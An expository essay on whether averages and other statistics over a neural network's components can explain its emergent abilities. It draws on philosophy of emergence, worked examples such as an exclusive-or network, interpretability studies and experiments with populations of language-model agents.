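# Whether statistics over components explain the emergent behaviour of AI systems

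## What is being asked, and the background it needs

Modern AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets by working through examples. People design the procedure but not the abilities it produces, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) observes that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms behind those abilities. For example, a language model trained only to predict the next word may turn out to be able to add three-digit numbers, though nobody programmed it to add. Behaviour that the whole system shows but no part shows alone is called emergent behaviour.

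Suppose a researcher follows such a model through its training and finds that an average over its neurons shifts during the same period that the model starts to add correctly. For example, the neurons' activity might grow or spread out more widely. This doesn't establish that the shift explains the new ability, because the two curves would look the same in three different cases. The addition might depend on the average, so that forcing it back down would take the ability away. The average might instead have shifted because the model had learned to add, in which case the finding only redescribes the new ability in numbers. Or a third change, such as a new setting in the training procedure, might have produced both.

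### Weights, activations and training

A neural network consists of simple units, the neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result a is the neuron's activation. One common σ turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Without a nonlinear σ, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the output, which in a language model is a probability for every possible next word. Weights stay fixed after training but activations change with every input, so a statistic over weights describes the network alone, while a statistic over activations describes the network together with its inputs.

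Language models use a design called the transformer, which also has attention heads, units that carry information from one position in the text to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that every head and every block of neurons adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream. This total is a sum over parts, but each part takes the total so far as input, so changing an early contribution changes the later ones too. "Component" means a part at whatever scale one picks, from a single weight or neuron up to an attention head, or one agent among many in a larger system.

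Training starts from random weights. The developers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the data; for a language model it is large when the model gave little probability to the word that in fact came next. An algorithm then works out, for every weight, which way a small change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. In symbols,

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

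where θ stands for all the weights together, t counts the steps, ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A training run is one trip through this procedure, and its seed is the number that fixes the random choices, the starting weights among them.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reduce a deep learning system to its architecture, its data, its task (the loss) and its learning rule. Researchers can inspect all four. They can also record every weight, activation and gradient at every step, which nobody studying brains or economies can do. In the paper's view, the obstacle is complexity, since hundreds of billions of quantities all act on one another. Nobody can read so many numbers one at a time, which is a large part of why averages are appealing.

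New abilities may also appear late and quickly. In grokking, a network soon gets its training examples right but only much later, sometimes abruptly, gets new examples right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a sudden change in behaviour after hidden internal variables cross a threshold. The report's opening question applies here too: could an average over neurons be one of those variables, or could it only change along with them?

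### What evaluation and interpretability measure

Evaluators give a model a finite set of inputs, compare its outputs with a standard and report a score. Two models with the same score, or even the same answers throughout, may still do very different computations. Barez and colleagues point out that one may rely on features that hold up in new situations and the other on a brittle shortcut. A score therefore shows that there is a behaviour to explain, but not how the model produces it.

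Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model between input and output. According to Barez and colleagues, mechanistic interpretability must study the model's internals and support its causal claims by intervening on them, for instance by switching a component off. They use "mechanism" to mean activations, units that represent information, or operations on them, organised so that together they produce a behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues describe the search for a mechanism as splitting the network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing those guesses.

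Splitting a model into neurons may not divide it into natural parts, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Averages over neurons have the same problem. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream gives the individual axes a special role, so one could rotate the whole coordinate system and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the relevant computation. For example, if a stream has two coordinates and its activity is (1, 1), the mean is 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the same activity is (√2, 0), and the mean is about 0.71. The mean therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes, whereas the sum of squares is 2 in both cases.

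Many statistics are measured inside the network, so the distinction between statistics and mechanisms is not the same as the one between outside and inside views. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also calls the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches misleading at best, because philosophical accounts of mechanistic explanation tie a mechanism closely to the behaviour it explains.

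*Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports a real case like the imagined researcher's. An image model was trained normally for two passes over its data, then training continued from the same saved state under different altered settings. At one early step, the training loss was 6.869 in one continuation and 6.809 in another, a difference within ordinary noise. A single number computed from the model's internal activity already distinguished the two, and this early separation was associated with a later gain in how well the model grouped its images. The experiment used one seed per condition and thresholds chosen after the fact, so the early separation could be luck. Even if many seeds confirmed it, the result would show only that the number gives early warning of the later grouping. Testing whether the grouping depends on the number would require changing the number and measuring the grouping.

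### Four kinds of pooling

An aggregate statistic is a single number computed from many items. People who argue about whether such numbers explain anything often have different items in mind.

A statistic may pool over components, such as a network's weights. A simple example is the weights' average size. A more detailed one is their spectrum, which lists how much they vary along each independent direction. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite then-unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on a pattern in which the loss on new data falls as networks grow, rises, and falls again. At the peak in loss, the spectrum changes from an exponential shape to one with no characteristic scale. They interpret this change of shape as a sign that the network has reorganised itself. The fact that the spectrum and the loss change together does not by itself show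 which change depends on the other.

Pooling over inputs, by contrast, means averaging each neuron's activation over a set of inputs, such as all the pictures of cats shown to a trained classifier. The result is a list with one average per neuron, called the class mean. Simon and colleagues report that by the end of training, the last hidden layer's activity for any picture is close to the mean of its class, and the class means are equally far from one another.

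A network with two neurons shows why the difference matters. In the first version, neuron A has activation 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and neuron B has the reverse. In the second, both neurons have activation 0.5 for every picture. In both versions, averaging over neurons gives 0.5 for every picture, and averaging over an equal mix of cats and dogs gives 0.5 for every neuron. Neither average shows that the first version separates cats from dogs perfectly while the second cannot separate them at all. The class means do show this, since they are (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for dogs in the first version and (0.5, 0.5) for both in the second. They average within each class but keep the neurons separate, which preserves the information this particular behaviour depends on.

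A test score combines the results of many separate items. On a test of three-digit addition that Krakauer and colleagues cite, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights) got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. A model could score 8% by reliably solving one small family of easy sums or by having about a one in twelve chance of getting any sum right, and these two abilities would need different explanations.

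The last kind of pool consists of whole training runs or models of different sizes. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) deals with how the moment an ability appears varies from seed to seed, even when every other setting is the same. If ten runs each acquire an ability in one jump, at ten different training steps, their average rises gradually in small jumps, unlike any of the individual runs. Across sizes, the best-known regularities are the scaling laws. Within a family of models, the final loss falls as a power of the model's size, roughly L ∝ N^(−α) for N parameters, and similarly for data and computing power. According to Simon and colleagues, nobody can yet derive the exponent α in advance for realistic systems.

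A single headline can mix these up. In the addition example, "80%" is calculated over test items, the rise from 8% to 80% compares models of different sizes, and neither is a statistic over neurons. A smooth scaling law is likewise poor evidence that an average over neurons explains anything, because it relates model size to loss and would look the same whatever the neurons were doing.

### Temperature and average income

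The best precedent for explaining by averages comes from physics. Physicists first found the laws that connect a gas's pressure, temperature and volume without looking into what molecules do, and derived them from the statistics of many particles only later, a history that *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recalls as a model for AI. The derivation shows what the average contributes. Pressure comes from molecules hitting the walls, and for N molecules of mass m in a volume V it obeys

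PV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩

where ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed. Temperature T measures the average energy of motion, ½m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2)kT, with k a constant of nature. Put the second equation into the first and the result is PV = NkT, the ideal gas law. Only the average squared speed appears in it. Swap the speeds of any two molecules, or speed some up and slow others down so that the average squared speed stays put, and the pressure remains the same. Heat a sealed vessel and the pressure rises by the predicted amount. Simon and colleagues add that the law belongs, strictly, to a limit of infinitely many particles and yet describes real quantities of gas accurately, and they hope for something similar from very large networks.

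A country's average income is a more doubtful case. Two countries can both have an average of 30,000 dollars, even if nearly everybody in one works for a wage close to that sum, while a few owners of oil wells in the other collect most of the money. Knowing the average would therefore explain almost nothing about why people in either country earn what they do. It is also circular to explain incomes by an average computed from them. Economic aggregates can still be useful in a theory of the whole economy, even if they don't explain where one household's money comes from. Krakauer and colleagues, for example, include unemployment levels and interest rates in "effective (though imperfect)" theories of recessions.

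Neural networks do not obviously belong with either. The molecules of a pure gas are interchangeable and untrained, whereas training adjusts each weight of a network separately. Krakauer and colleagues emphasise this difference, but they also accept that systems which learn can have global properties for which the microscopic details cease to matter, so the difference alone does not decide the question.

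### Two answers

Simon and colleagues argue for statistical explanation. They expect a theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, that mainly describes coarse aggregate statistics and makes numerical predictions that experiments can refute. In its strongest form, their answer is that in a system of billions of interacting weights, the aggregate quantities are the ones that follow laws, and deriving those laws from the architecture, data, loss and learning rule explains the system as physics explains a gas. They claim this only for well-chosen statistics, and concede that most large-scale quantities seem to follow no simple law.

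The other answer comes from mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes as explaining the behaviour of networks by their internal representations and computations. The strongest form of this answer is that only the parts and their organisation explain behaviour. On this view, a researcher may learn from an average that something in the model changed, but explaining why it answers 579 to 123 + 456 requires knowing which components pass what to which others. Barez and colleagues are more guarded, holding that mechanistic analysis supports the strongest claims of any interpretability method but is resource-intensive and often incomplete.

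The two research programmes are less opposed than the two answers. Simon and colleagues compare theirs to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and want each to help the other. In an interview with Imbue, one of the institutions he works for, Jamie Simon even calls learning mechanics a "mechanistic" science, so that word alone doesn't distinguish the two programmes. They differ more clearly in what they want to predict. Simon and colleagues ask for accurate predictions of the average case. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. A theory could predict a model's final loss to the second decimal place without predicting whether the model will get 123 + 456 right.

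## Emergent behaviour, and when a whole is more than a sum over its parts

A language model can add three-digit numbers and no single neuron in it can, but that alone is a poor reason to call the ability emergent. *The Material Mind*, a philosophical work on mental properties, gives the example of a person who weighs 70 kilograms. No part of her body weighs that much, so her weight would count as emergent too, although it is only the sum of her parts' weights. *Emergence Made Ontological?* (Huneman, 2008) objects more generally that definitions comparing wholes with parts make many ordinary properties emergent. A further condition is needed to distinguish the ability to add from the weight of a body. At least four are in use, and the choice among them partly determines whether an average could ever explain an emergent behaviour.

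### Abilities that smaller models lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Accuracy typically stays close to chance until models reach a certain size, and then rises well above chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this definition, but notes the objection that the suddenness may come from how tests are scored.

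The size at which an ability appears differs between model families. Accuracy on arithmetic with three-digit numbers rose clearly above chance at 13 billion parameters in the GPT-3 family, but only at 68 billion in the LaMDA family. Wei and colleagues accept that better training data could lower such thresholds, and that no single number captures a model's scale.

It is easy to misread why a model fails. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance at 175 billion parameters when given one example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Later, a 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance without the major design change they had proposed.

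This definition compares models with one another and doesn't mention their components, so it leaves open whether a statistic over neurons could explain the ability. It also makes emergence depend on the available forecasting methods. If somebody found a quantity in small models that reliably predicted when larger ones would learn to add, addition would stop being emergent in this sense, even though the models hadn't changed. Wei and colleagues find few compelling explanations of why abilities appear when they do. One intuition they offer is that a problem with l successive steps may need a network at least roughly l layers deep. That would depend on how the neurons are arranged, since the same neurons in a single layer could not work through the steps in order.

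According to Krakauer and colleagues, most of the roughly 100 papers in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate emergence with an abrupt appearance of this kind. Other sciences use the word differently. McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025) reviews examples from physics to sociology and takes the defining feature to be novelty, a property that the parts lack. He notes that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for it.

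### Behaviour that only simulation can derive

Philosophers have often meant something stronger by emergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces the idea back at least to Aristotle, who held that mental powers required a particular arrangement of matter but were distinct from it and could act on it. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) finds a modern version of this view "uncomfortably like magic", because the whole would influence its parts in a way the parts' own powers could not explain. He proposes a more modest notion.

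A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it only by simulating the system's parts. The simulation starts from the system's initial conditions and repeatedly applies the rule that fixes each part's next state, taking into account any later outside influences.

Bedau's example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours were alive, and otherwise dies. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so anybody can work out where it will be after 4,000 steps without simulating each step. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off gliders. Running the rule shows that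 it settles down after 1,103 steps, but nobody knows a formula that gives this number in advance.

In Conway's Game of Life, the number of living cells is an aggregate statistic, and it is a poor predictor of what happens next. One step later, three living cells in a row become another row of three, three in an L shape become a square of four, and three that are far apart all die.

Bedau intends weak emergence to be a fact about systems rather than about human ignorance. On his account, even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to simulate a weakly emergent system to derive its behaviour. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that critics such as Wilson doubt that the definition is about systems, since it is based on what one can derive and so seems to concern knowledge. Huneman defends a similar idea as objective, arguing that whether a simulation can be compressed doesn't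 depend on anybody's cognitive abilities. Either way, the definition is hard to apply to a trained network, because one would have to prove that there is no shortcut to simulating it.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues that nobody can derive a network's abilities analytically from the activity of its neurons. It relies partly on an experiment by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could have the same effect as redrawing all of them. This is good evidence that predicting the final weights requires running the training, but weaker evidence that abilities can't be derived from neuron activity, because two runs can end with quite different weights and the same accuracy. Similarly, the paths of gas molecules are extremely sensitive to small disturbances, but the gas's pressure still follows from the molecules' average squared speed.

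Behaviour is not weakly emergent if a law about averages follows from the system's rule and the starting average can be computed directly, because the law would then be a shortcut that avoids simulation. Researchers studying weakly emergent behaviour might still discover a law about averages by observation, or find that an average measured partway through a run predicts the rest. Bedau allows for this when he warns that a simulation can obscure simpler large-scale explanations, which may hold across systems with different rules.

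### A new description that leaves out the details

In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of parts need new concepts and laws. Wei and colleagues trace their definition of emergence to this essay, but Krakauer and colleagues think that AI researchers have mostly lost sight of its argument. In their reading, "different" refers to new coarse variables and the rules connecting them. Adding the details does not improve predictions made from these variables. For example, fluid dynamics describes water with a few bulk quantities instead of the position and momentum of every molecule. Emergence in this sense does not have to be sudden.

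Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: adding more components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation permits a new description.
- Compression: the system itself uses compressed representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
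- Novel bases: the system acquires an internal "alphabet", a set of elements in which it encodes regularities.
- Generalisation: abilities acquired on one task help the system with others.

The phrase "at least some" is loose because two systems could both qualify without meeting any of the same conditions. The list also combines conditions about the descriptions scientists can give (scaling and criticality) with conditions about the representations the system uses (compression and novel bases). These don't always occur together. A gas, for example, has a short description but represents nothing. According to Krakauer and colleagues, the common minimum is a coarse description that is shorter than the detailed one and still predicts.

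Krakauer and colleagues also separate two kinds of emergence by where the complexity comes from. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple and nearly identical parts, such as molecules, produce complex behaviour through simple interactions. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the parts have absorbed structure from a complex environment, as in brains, economies and language models. A network's abilities may therefore come more from structure in its data than from the collective behaviour of generic parts. For knowledge-in systems, they require evidence about both the large-scale property and the local mechanism that produces it.

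A jump in a test score isn't enough to show emergence. An ordinary computer program may fail completely until a programmer adds its last control loop and then work perfectly, and nobody needs the concept of emergence to explain that. Krakauer and colleagues are equally cautious when a network's loss falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. Simple regression can show the same pattern, so they instead emphasize the accompanying change in the spectrum of the network's weights. They find the evidence for emergence incomplete even in a network that seems to track the board in Othello.

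A coarse description of this kind need not be a sum or an average. In the Game of Life, "a glider at this position, in this phase" summarises a large region and lets us predict what will happen there as long as nothing else interferes. We could not make that prediction from the number of live cells alone, because it depends on how the glider's five cells are arranged.

### Properties that depend on arrangement

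The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt asks when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. In *Aggregativity*, Wimsatt (1997) writes that most scientists call a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. Elsewhere he gives the example of an electronic oscillator. None of its components oscillates alone, but connecting a resistor, a capacitor and an inductor to a voltage source in the right way produces an oscillator. Its behaviour is emergent but not mysterious, since theory relates the frequency to the properties of the parts.

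Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions for a property to be aggregative:

- Intersubstitution: the property stays the same when one rearranges the parts or exchanges them for equivalent ones.
- Size scaling: adding or removing parts changes at most the amount of the property, not its kind.
- Decomposition and reaggregation: the property stays the same when one takes the parts apart into groups and puts them together again.
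- Linearity: the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property.

A property that fails any of the four conditions is emergent to that extent. Wimsatt suspects that the conditions are not fully independent. He also stresses that a property may meet them under one way of dividing the system into parts and fail them under another. This matters for neural networks because neurons may not be their natural parts.

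A property of a whole can be aggregative without being a sum over its parts. Three ideal amplifiers that multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5 will multiply it by 30 when connected in a row, whatever their order, and Wimsatt counts this as aggregative. But the arrangement matters if two of them work side by side and the third amplifies the sum of their outputs. With 2 and 3 side by side, the total is (2 + 3) × 5 = 25. With 2 and 5 side by side, it is (2 + 5) × 3 = 21. The arrangement had seemed irrelevant only because the amplifiers were always in a row. Real amplifiers also distort signals that are too weak or too strong, so their order matters even in a row.

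Wimsatt concludes that when a property looks aggregative, it is usually because somebody has held the arrangement of the parts fixed or used an approximation. Among the natural properties in his table of examples, only mass passes all four conditions without qualification. Even volume fails, because a dissolved substance and its solvent can take up less space together than apart.

### What follows from the choice of definition

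The same case can be emergent under some of the four definitions but not others. The table applies all four to the pressure of an ideal gas, the path of an undisturbed glider and three-digit addition in GPT-3.

| Definition | Gas pressure | Glider's path | Addition in GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent in smaller models (Wei and colleagues) | Does not apply | Does not apply | Emergent |
| Derivable only by simulation (Bedau) | Not emergent | Not emergent | Unproven |
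| New description that screens off details (Krakauer and colleagues) | Emergent | Emergent | Unproven without evidence from inside the model |
| Not aggregative (Wimsatt) | Not emergent, in the ideal case | Emergent | Almost certainly emergent |

Gas pressure depends only on an average, which makes it emergent under Krakauer and colleagues' definition but rules it out under Wimsatt's. It is therefore an example of averages explaining emergent behaviour only under the first definition.

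Wimsatt's definition nearly settles in advance whether statistics over components can explain emergent behaviour. If a property depends on arrangement, there are two systems with the same parts, arranged differently, of which only one has the property. Every sum, mean or variance of the parts' own fixed properties is the same for both systems, so no such number can explain the difference. Anyone who calls a behaviour emergent in Krakauer and colleagues' sense has already claimed that a good coarse description exists, but it remains open which description that is and whether it is an average.

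### Shuffled weights and relabelled neurons

A small network makes the point about arrangement concrete. It computes exclusive-or, whose output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two hidden neurons, A and B, each add up the inputs x₁ and x₂, and B also subtracts 1. Both turn negative results into zero:

A = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = A − 2B

| Inputs | A | B | Output | Output with −2 and 1 exchanged |
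|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

The last column shows the result of swapping the output layer's two weights, so that A gets −2 and B gets 1. The swap doesn't change the layer's mean, variance or histogram, which counts how many weights have each value, but the network no longer computes exclusive-or.

Relabelling the neurons, by contrast, leaves the function unchanged. If A and B trade places but each keeps its incoming weights, its constant and its outgoing weight, the histograms again stay the same, and the output is still A − 2B. In much larger networks too, reordering the neurons of a hidden layer doesn't change the function as long as every connection moves with its neuron, but shuffling the individual weights at random within each layer would destroy almost any trained ability.

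So no statistic computed from weight histograms alone can determine what a network does. Before training, however, developers usually draw a layer's weights independently from a single distribution, so shuffling them produces another equally likely starting point. At that stage, the distribution determines how a typical network will behave. Training then puts information into the arrangement of the weights, which is what Krakauer and colleagues mean by knowledge going in.

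Some statistics also depend on how the weights are arranged. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons, and each neuron has weight 1 on its own input and 0 on the other. The layer's spectrum, which measures how strongly it stretches signals along independent directions, is (1, 1). If both 1s belong to the same neuron instead, the spectrum becomes (√2, 0), although the histogram of weights is unchanged. Even the spectrum doesn't determine the function the network computes, because if the two neurons in the original layer exchange their incoming weights while the next layer stays the same, the spectrum remains (1, 1) but the network's output generally changes.

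A histogram of weights could still be a good predictor in practice, despite the shuffling argument. Training doesn't produce shuffled networks, and among the networks it does produce, a certain spread of weights might always accompany a certain ability. A researcher could then use the spread to detect the ability, even though the ability depends on something else.

### Information that only a combination carries

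Exclusive-or also shows how a sum over parts can miss everything. Suppose that each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Information theory measures how much one variable reveals about another by the reduction in uncertainty, in bits:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

X carries H(Y) − H(Y|X) bits of information about Y, where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Suppose Y is the exclusive-or of two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is then also equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Learning either input alone leaves the output just as uncertain, so each input carries 0 bits about it. Together the inputs determine the output, so the pair carries 1 bit, even though the separate contributions add up to 0. Information that a combination carries beyond what its members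 provide is called synergy. The opposite case is redundancy. If two such inputs are copies of each other and the output repeats them, each carries 1 bit and so does the pair, even though the separate contributions add up to 2.

Marín (2025) claims in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* that simply aggregating probabilities fails to describe behaviour that arises from interacting parts. Exclusive-or supports part of this claim, because statistics about each input separately don't help predict its output. But the 1 bit of information that the pair gives about the output is also a statistic, pooled over many cases with the two inputs kept together. Even the sum x₁ + x₂ determines the output, which is 1 when the sum is 1 and 0 otherwise.

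This last fact limits what we can conclude from Wimsatt's definition. Exclusive-or meets his condition on rearrangement, since swapping the inputs doesn't change the output, but fails his condition on linearity. A property that fails only linearity isn't a sum of separate contributions, but it may still be a more complicated function of a sum. If a property depends on arrangement, as the network's function depends on where its weights are, no function of the pooled parts can determine it.

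Synergy also depends on the inputs, so a measured synergy describes a system together with a set of inputs. If the first input is 1 in 90% of cases, the output is usually the opposite of the second input, and the second input alone then gives about 0.53 bits of information about the output.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applies such measures to several families of language models, comparing how much information components carry jointly with how much they carry redundantly. The middle layers were more synergistic, and the early and late layers more redundant. Networks with random weights did not show this pattern, so training must have produced it. Ablating the synergistic components changed the models' behaviour and harmed their performance disproportionately. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, helped more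 when applied to the synergistic parts than to the redundant ones, while training on example answers showed no such advantage.

The ablations make this stronger evidence than correlations alone would be. They don't fully establish that synergy makes these components important, because middle layers also differ from early and late ones in other ways. A cleaner test would compare high- and low-synergy components within the same layer. Measures based on pairs can also miss synergy among larger groups. For example, if the output indicates whether an odd number of three random binary inputs are 1, any two inputs provide no information about it, but all three together provide 1 bit.

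### Selective neurons and the effect of removing them

Inferring that a whole has a property because its parts have it is the fallacy of composition. The reverse inference, from whole to parts, is the fallacy of division. Both inferences are safe for some properties. If every part of a machine is made of steel, so is the machine. The inferences become unreliable when the property depends on how the parts interact, as research on single neurons illustrates.

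Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class of picture. A natural assumption is that a network distinguishes the classes well because such neurons do. Morcos and colleagues tested it in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018). They gave each neuron a selectivity score:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The researchers then ablated neurons in several image classifiers and found that a neuron's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the network lost.

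The exclusive-or network shows how this can happen. The two classes are its possible outputs, 0 and 1, and any output above 0.5 counts as a 1. Neuron A averages 1 for both classes, so its selectivity is 0. Neuron B averages 0.5 for one class and 0 for the other, so its selectivity is 1. The network still gets three of the four cases right without B, but only two without A, which is no better than guessing. A matters more despite being completely unselective, because B is useful only as a correction to A's contribution.

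Ablation has its own weakness. If several neurons in a network do the same job, removing one does little harm. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020) by changing selectivity throughout a network during training, using a term in the loss that rewarded or penalised the neurons' average selectivity. Penalising it raised the accuracy of one network, ResNet18, by more than 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. In another, ResNet20, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and cutting it nearly to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

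These are older results on image classifiers, and they don't establish how selective neurons behave in current language models. But the method directly tests whether an average over components explains a behaviour. When the researchers changed mean selectivity, accuracy mostly stayed the same or moved in the opposite direction from what we would expect if mean selectivity explained why a classifier can tell classes apart. The exception was removing nearly all selectivity in ResNet20, which lowered accuracy slightly.

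### Groups of agents with a bias that no agent has alone

The parts of a system can also be AI models. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery and colleagues had groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents chose a name from a list. They gained points if they chose the same one and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and didn't know that it belonged to a larger group. Shared conventions still formed without central coordination.

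Some names also became the convention more often than others, sometimes even when individual agents, tested before they had any history, showed no preference. It would be the fallacy of division to infer from the group's bias that each agent was biased at the start, and the fallacy of composition to infer that unbiased agents would form an unbiased group.

A simplified model shows one way such a bias can arise. Suppose there are two names, A and B, and every agent is at first equally likely to choose either. After a failed match, an agent that chose A switches with probability 0.1, while an agent that chose B switches with probability 0.4. Each mismatch then adds 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 agents to the A side on average. When the group is evenly split, half of all meetings are mismatches, so A gains an average of 0.15 agents per meeting and the group tends to settle on A.

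The average difference in switching (0.3) predicts this outcome, while the average of the agents' first choices (exactly 50%) does not. Both are statistics over agents, but only the difference in switching measures how the agents respond to one another.

In another experiment, Ashery and colleagues introduced agents that always chose a rival name, and a large enough minority of these could overturn an established convention. The outcome depends on an even simpler number, the share of committed agents, which the researchers could change directly to see whether the group switched.

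## The difference between explaining a behaviour and restating it

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a medical candidate why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and they admit him to the profession. The phrase has become a byword for an answer that only repeats the question. Saying that a language model can add because it has acquired an arithmetical capability is an answer of the same kind. Citing the model's accuracy of 0.8 doesn't explain the behaviour either, because that figure only restates that the model gets 80% of its sums right.

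### What is wrong with a dormitive virtue

Most philosophers think the candidate's answer fails, but they disagree about why. The most common complaint, according to Taylor in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, is that the answer is circular, since "opium has a dormitive virtue" seems to state the same fact as "opium reliably induces sleep". Charles Peirce made this complaint in terms of grammar, in a passage that *Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009) reproduces. He said that the candidate turns a predicate into an abstract noun without changing the thought. If a defender replies that the virtue is a separate thing inside the opium that produces the sleep, the answer becomes mysterious instead of circular, because nobody knows anything else about this thing. Other critics object that the answer lacks causal detail about how opium acts on the body.

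Taylor also sees some merit in the candidate's answer, since it at least directs attention to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. The answer is more useful when the question is about a single occasion. If Laura fell asleep sooner than Sarah, we learn something from being told that Laura had taken something with a power to induce sleep and Sarah hadn't. The same words can therefore restate a general fact about opium and still help explain why Laura fell asleep sooner.

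### Deduction and self-explanation

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) proposed that one explains an event by deducing it from general laws together with particular conditions. For example, the mercury in a thermometer placed in hot water dips briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. The heat then reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. One can deduce both the dip and the rise from the laws of expansion and the facts about this thermometer.

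Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation has to exclude deductions that assume the event they are meant to explain. "Mary is blonde and blue-eyed" entails that Mary is blonde, but it doesn't explain why she is, even if one adds the law of gravitation. They call this complete self-explanation and exclude it by requiring that the conditions don't entail the event without the laws.

They then considered whether the conditions may overlap with the event at all. Suppose the law is that all copper conducts electricity, the condition is that this wire is copper, and the event to explain is that the wire conducts. Each of the two particular statements is equivalent to a pair of weaker ones:

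- "The wire is copper" means that it is copper or conducts, and that it is copper or doesn't conduct.
- "The wire conducts" means that it is copper or conducts, and that it isn't copper or conducts.

The condition "it is copper" and the event "it conducts" both contain the claim "it is copper, or it conducts", so to that extent the event explains itself. The rest of the event, "it isn't copper, or it conducts", follows from the law alone. Hempel and Oppenheim state as a theorem that every explanation of a particular fact divides in this way. If an explanation needs its conditions, it partly assumes what it explains. A ban on overlap would therefore exclude good explanations, and Hempel and Oppenheim don't impose one.

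Hempel and Oppenheim require that one can verify an explanation's conditions without verifying the event it explains. Suppose somebody tries to explain why Mount Everest is snowcapped using the law that all metals conduct heat well and the condition "Either the Eiffel Tower is made of metal and conducts heat badly, or Everest is snowcapped." The law rules out the first alternative, so the snow on Everest follows, although it doesn't follow from the condition alone. But anyone who accepts the law can verify the condition only by looking at Everest, so the explanation fails the requirement. A score on three-digit sums also fails it as an explanation of correct addition, because computing the score means marking the sums. The average size of the network's weights meets the requirement, since one can compute it without running the model.

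Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that they had no criterion for when one general law explains another. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from the conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law about gases, but this deduction only restates Kepler's laws, while the deduction from Newton's laws explains them.

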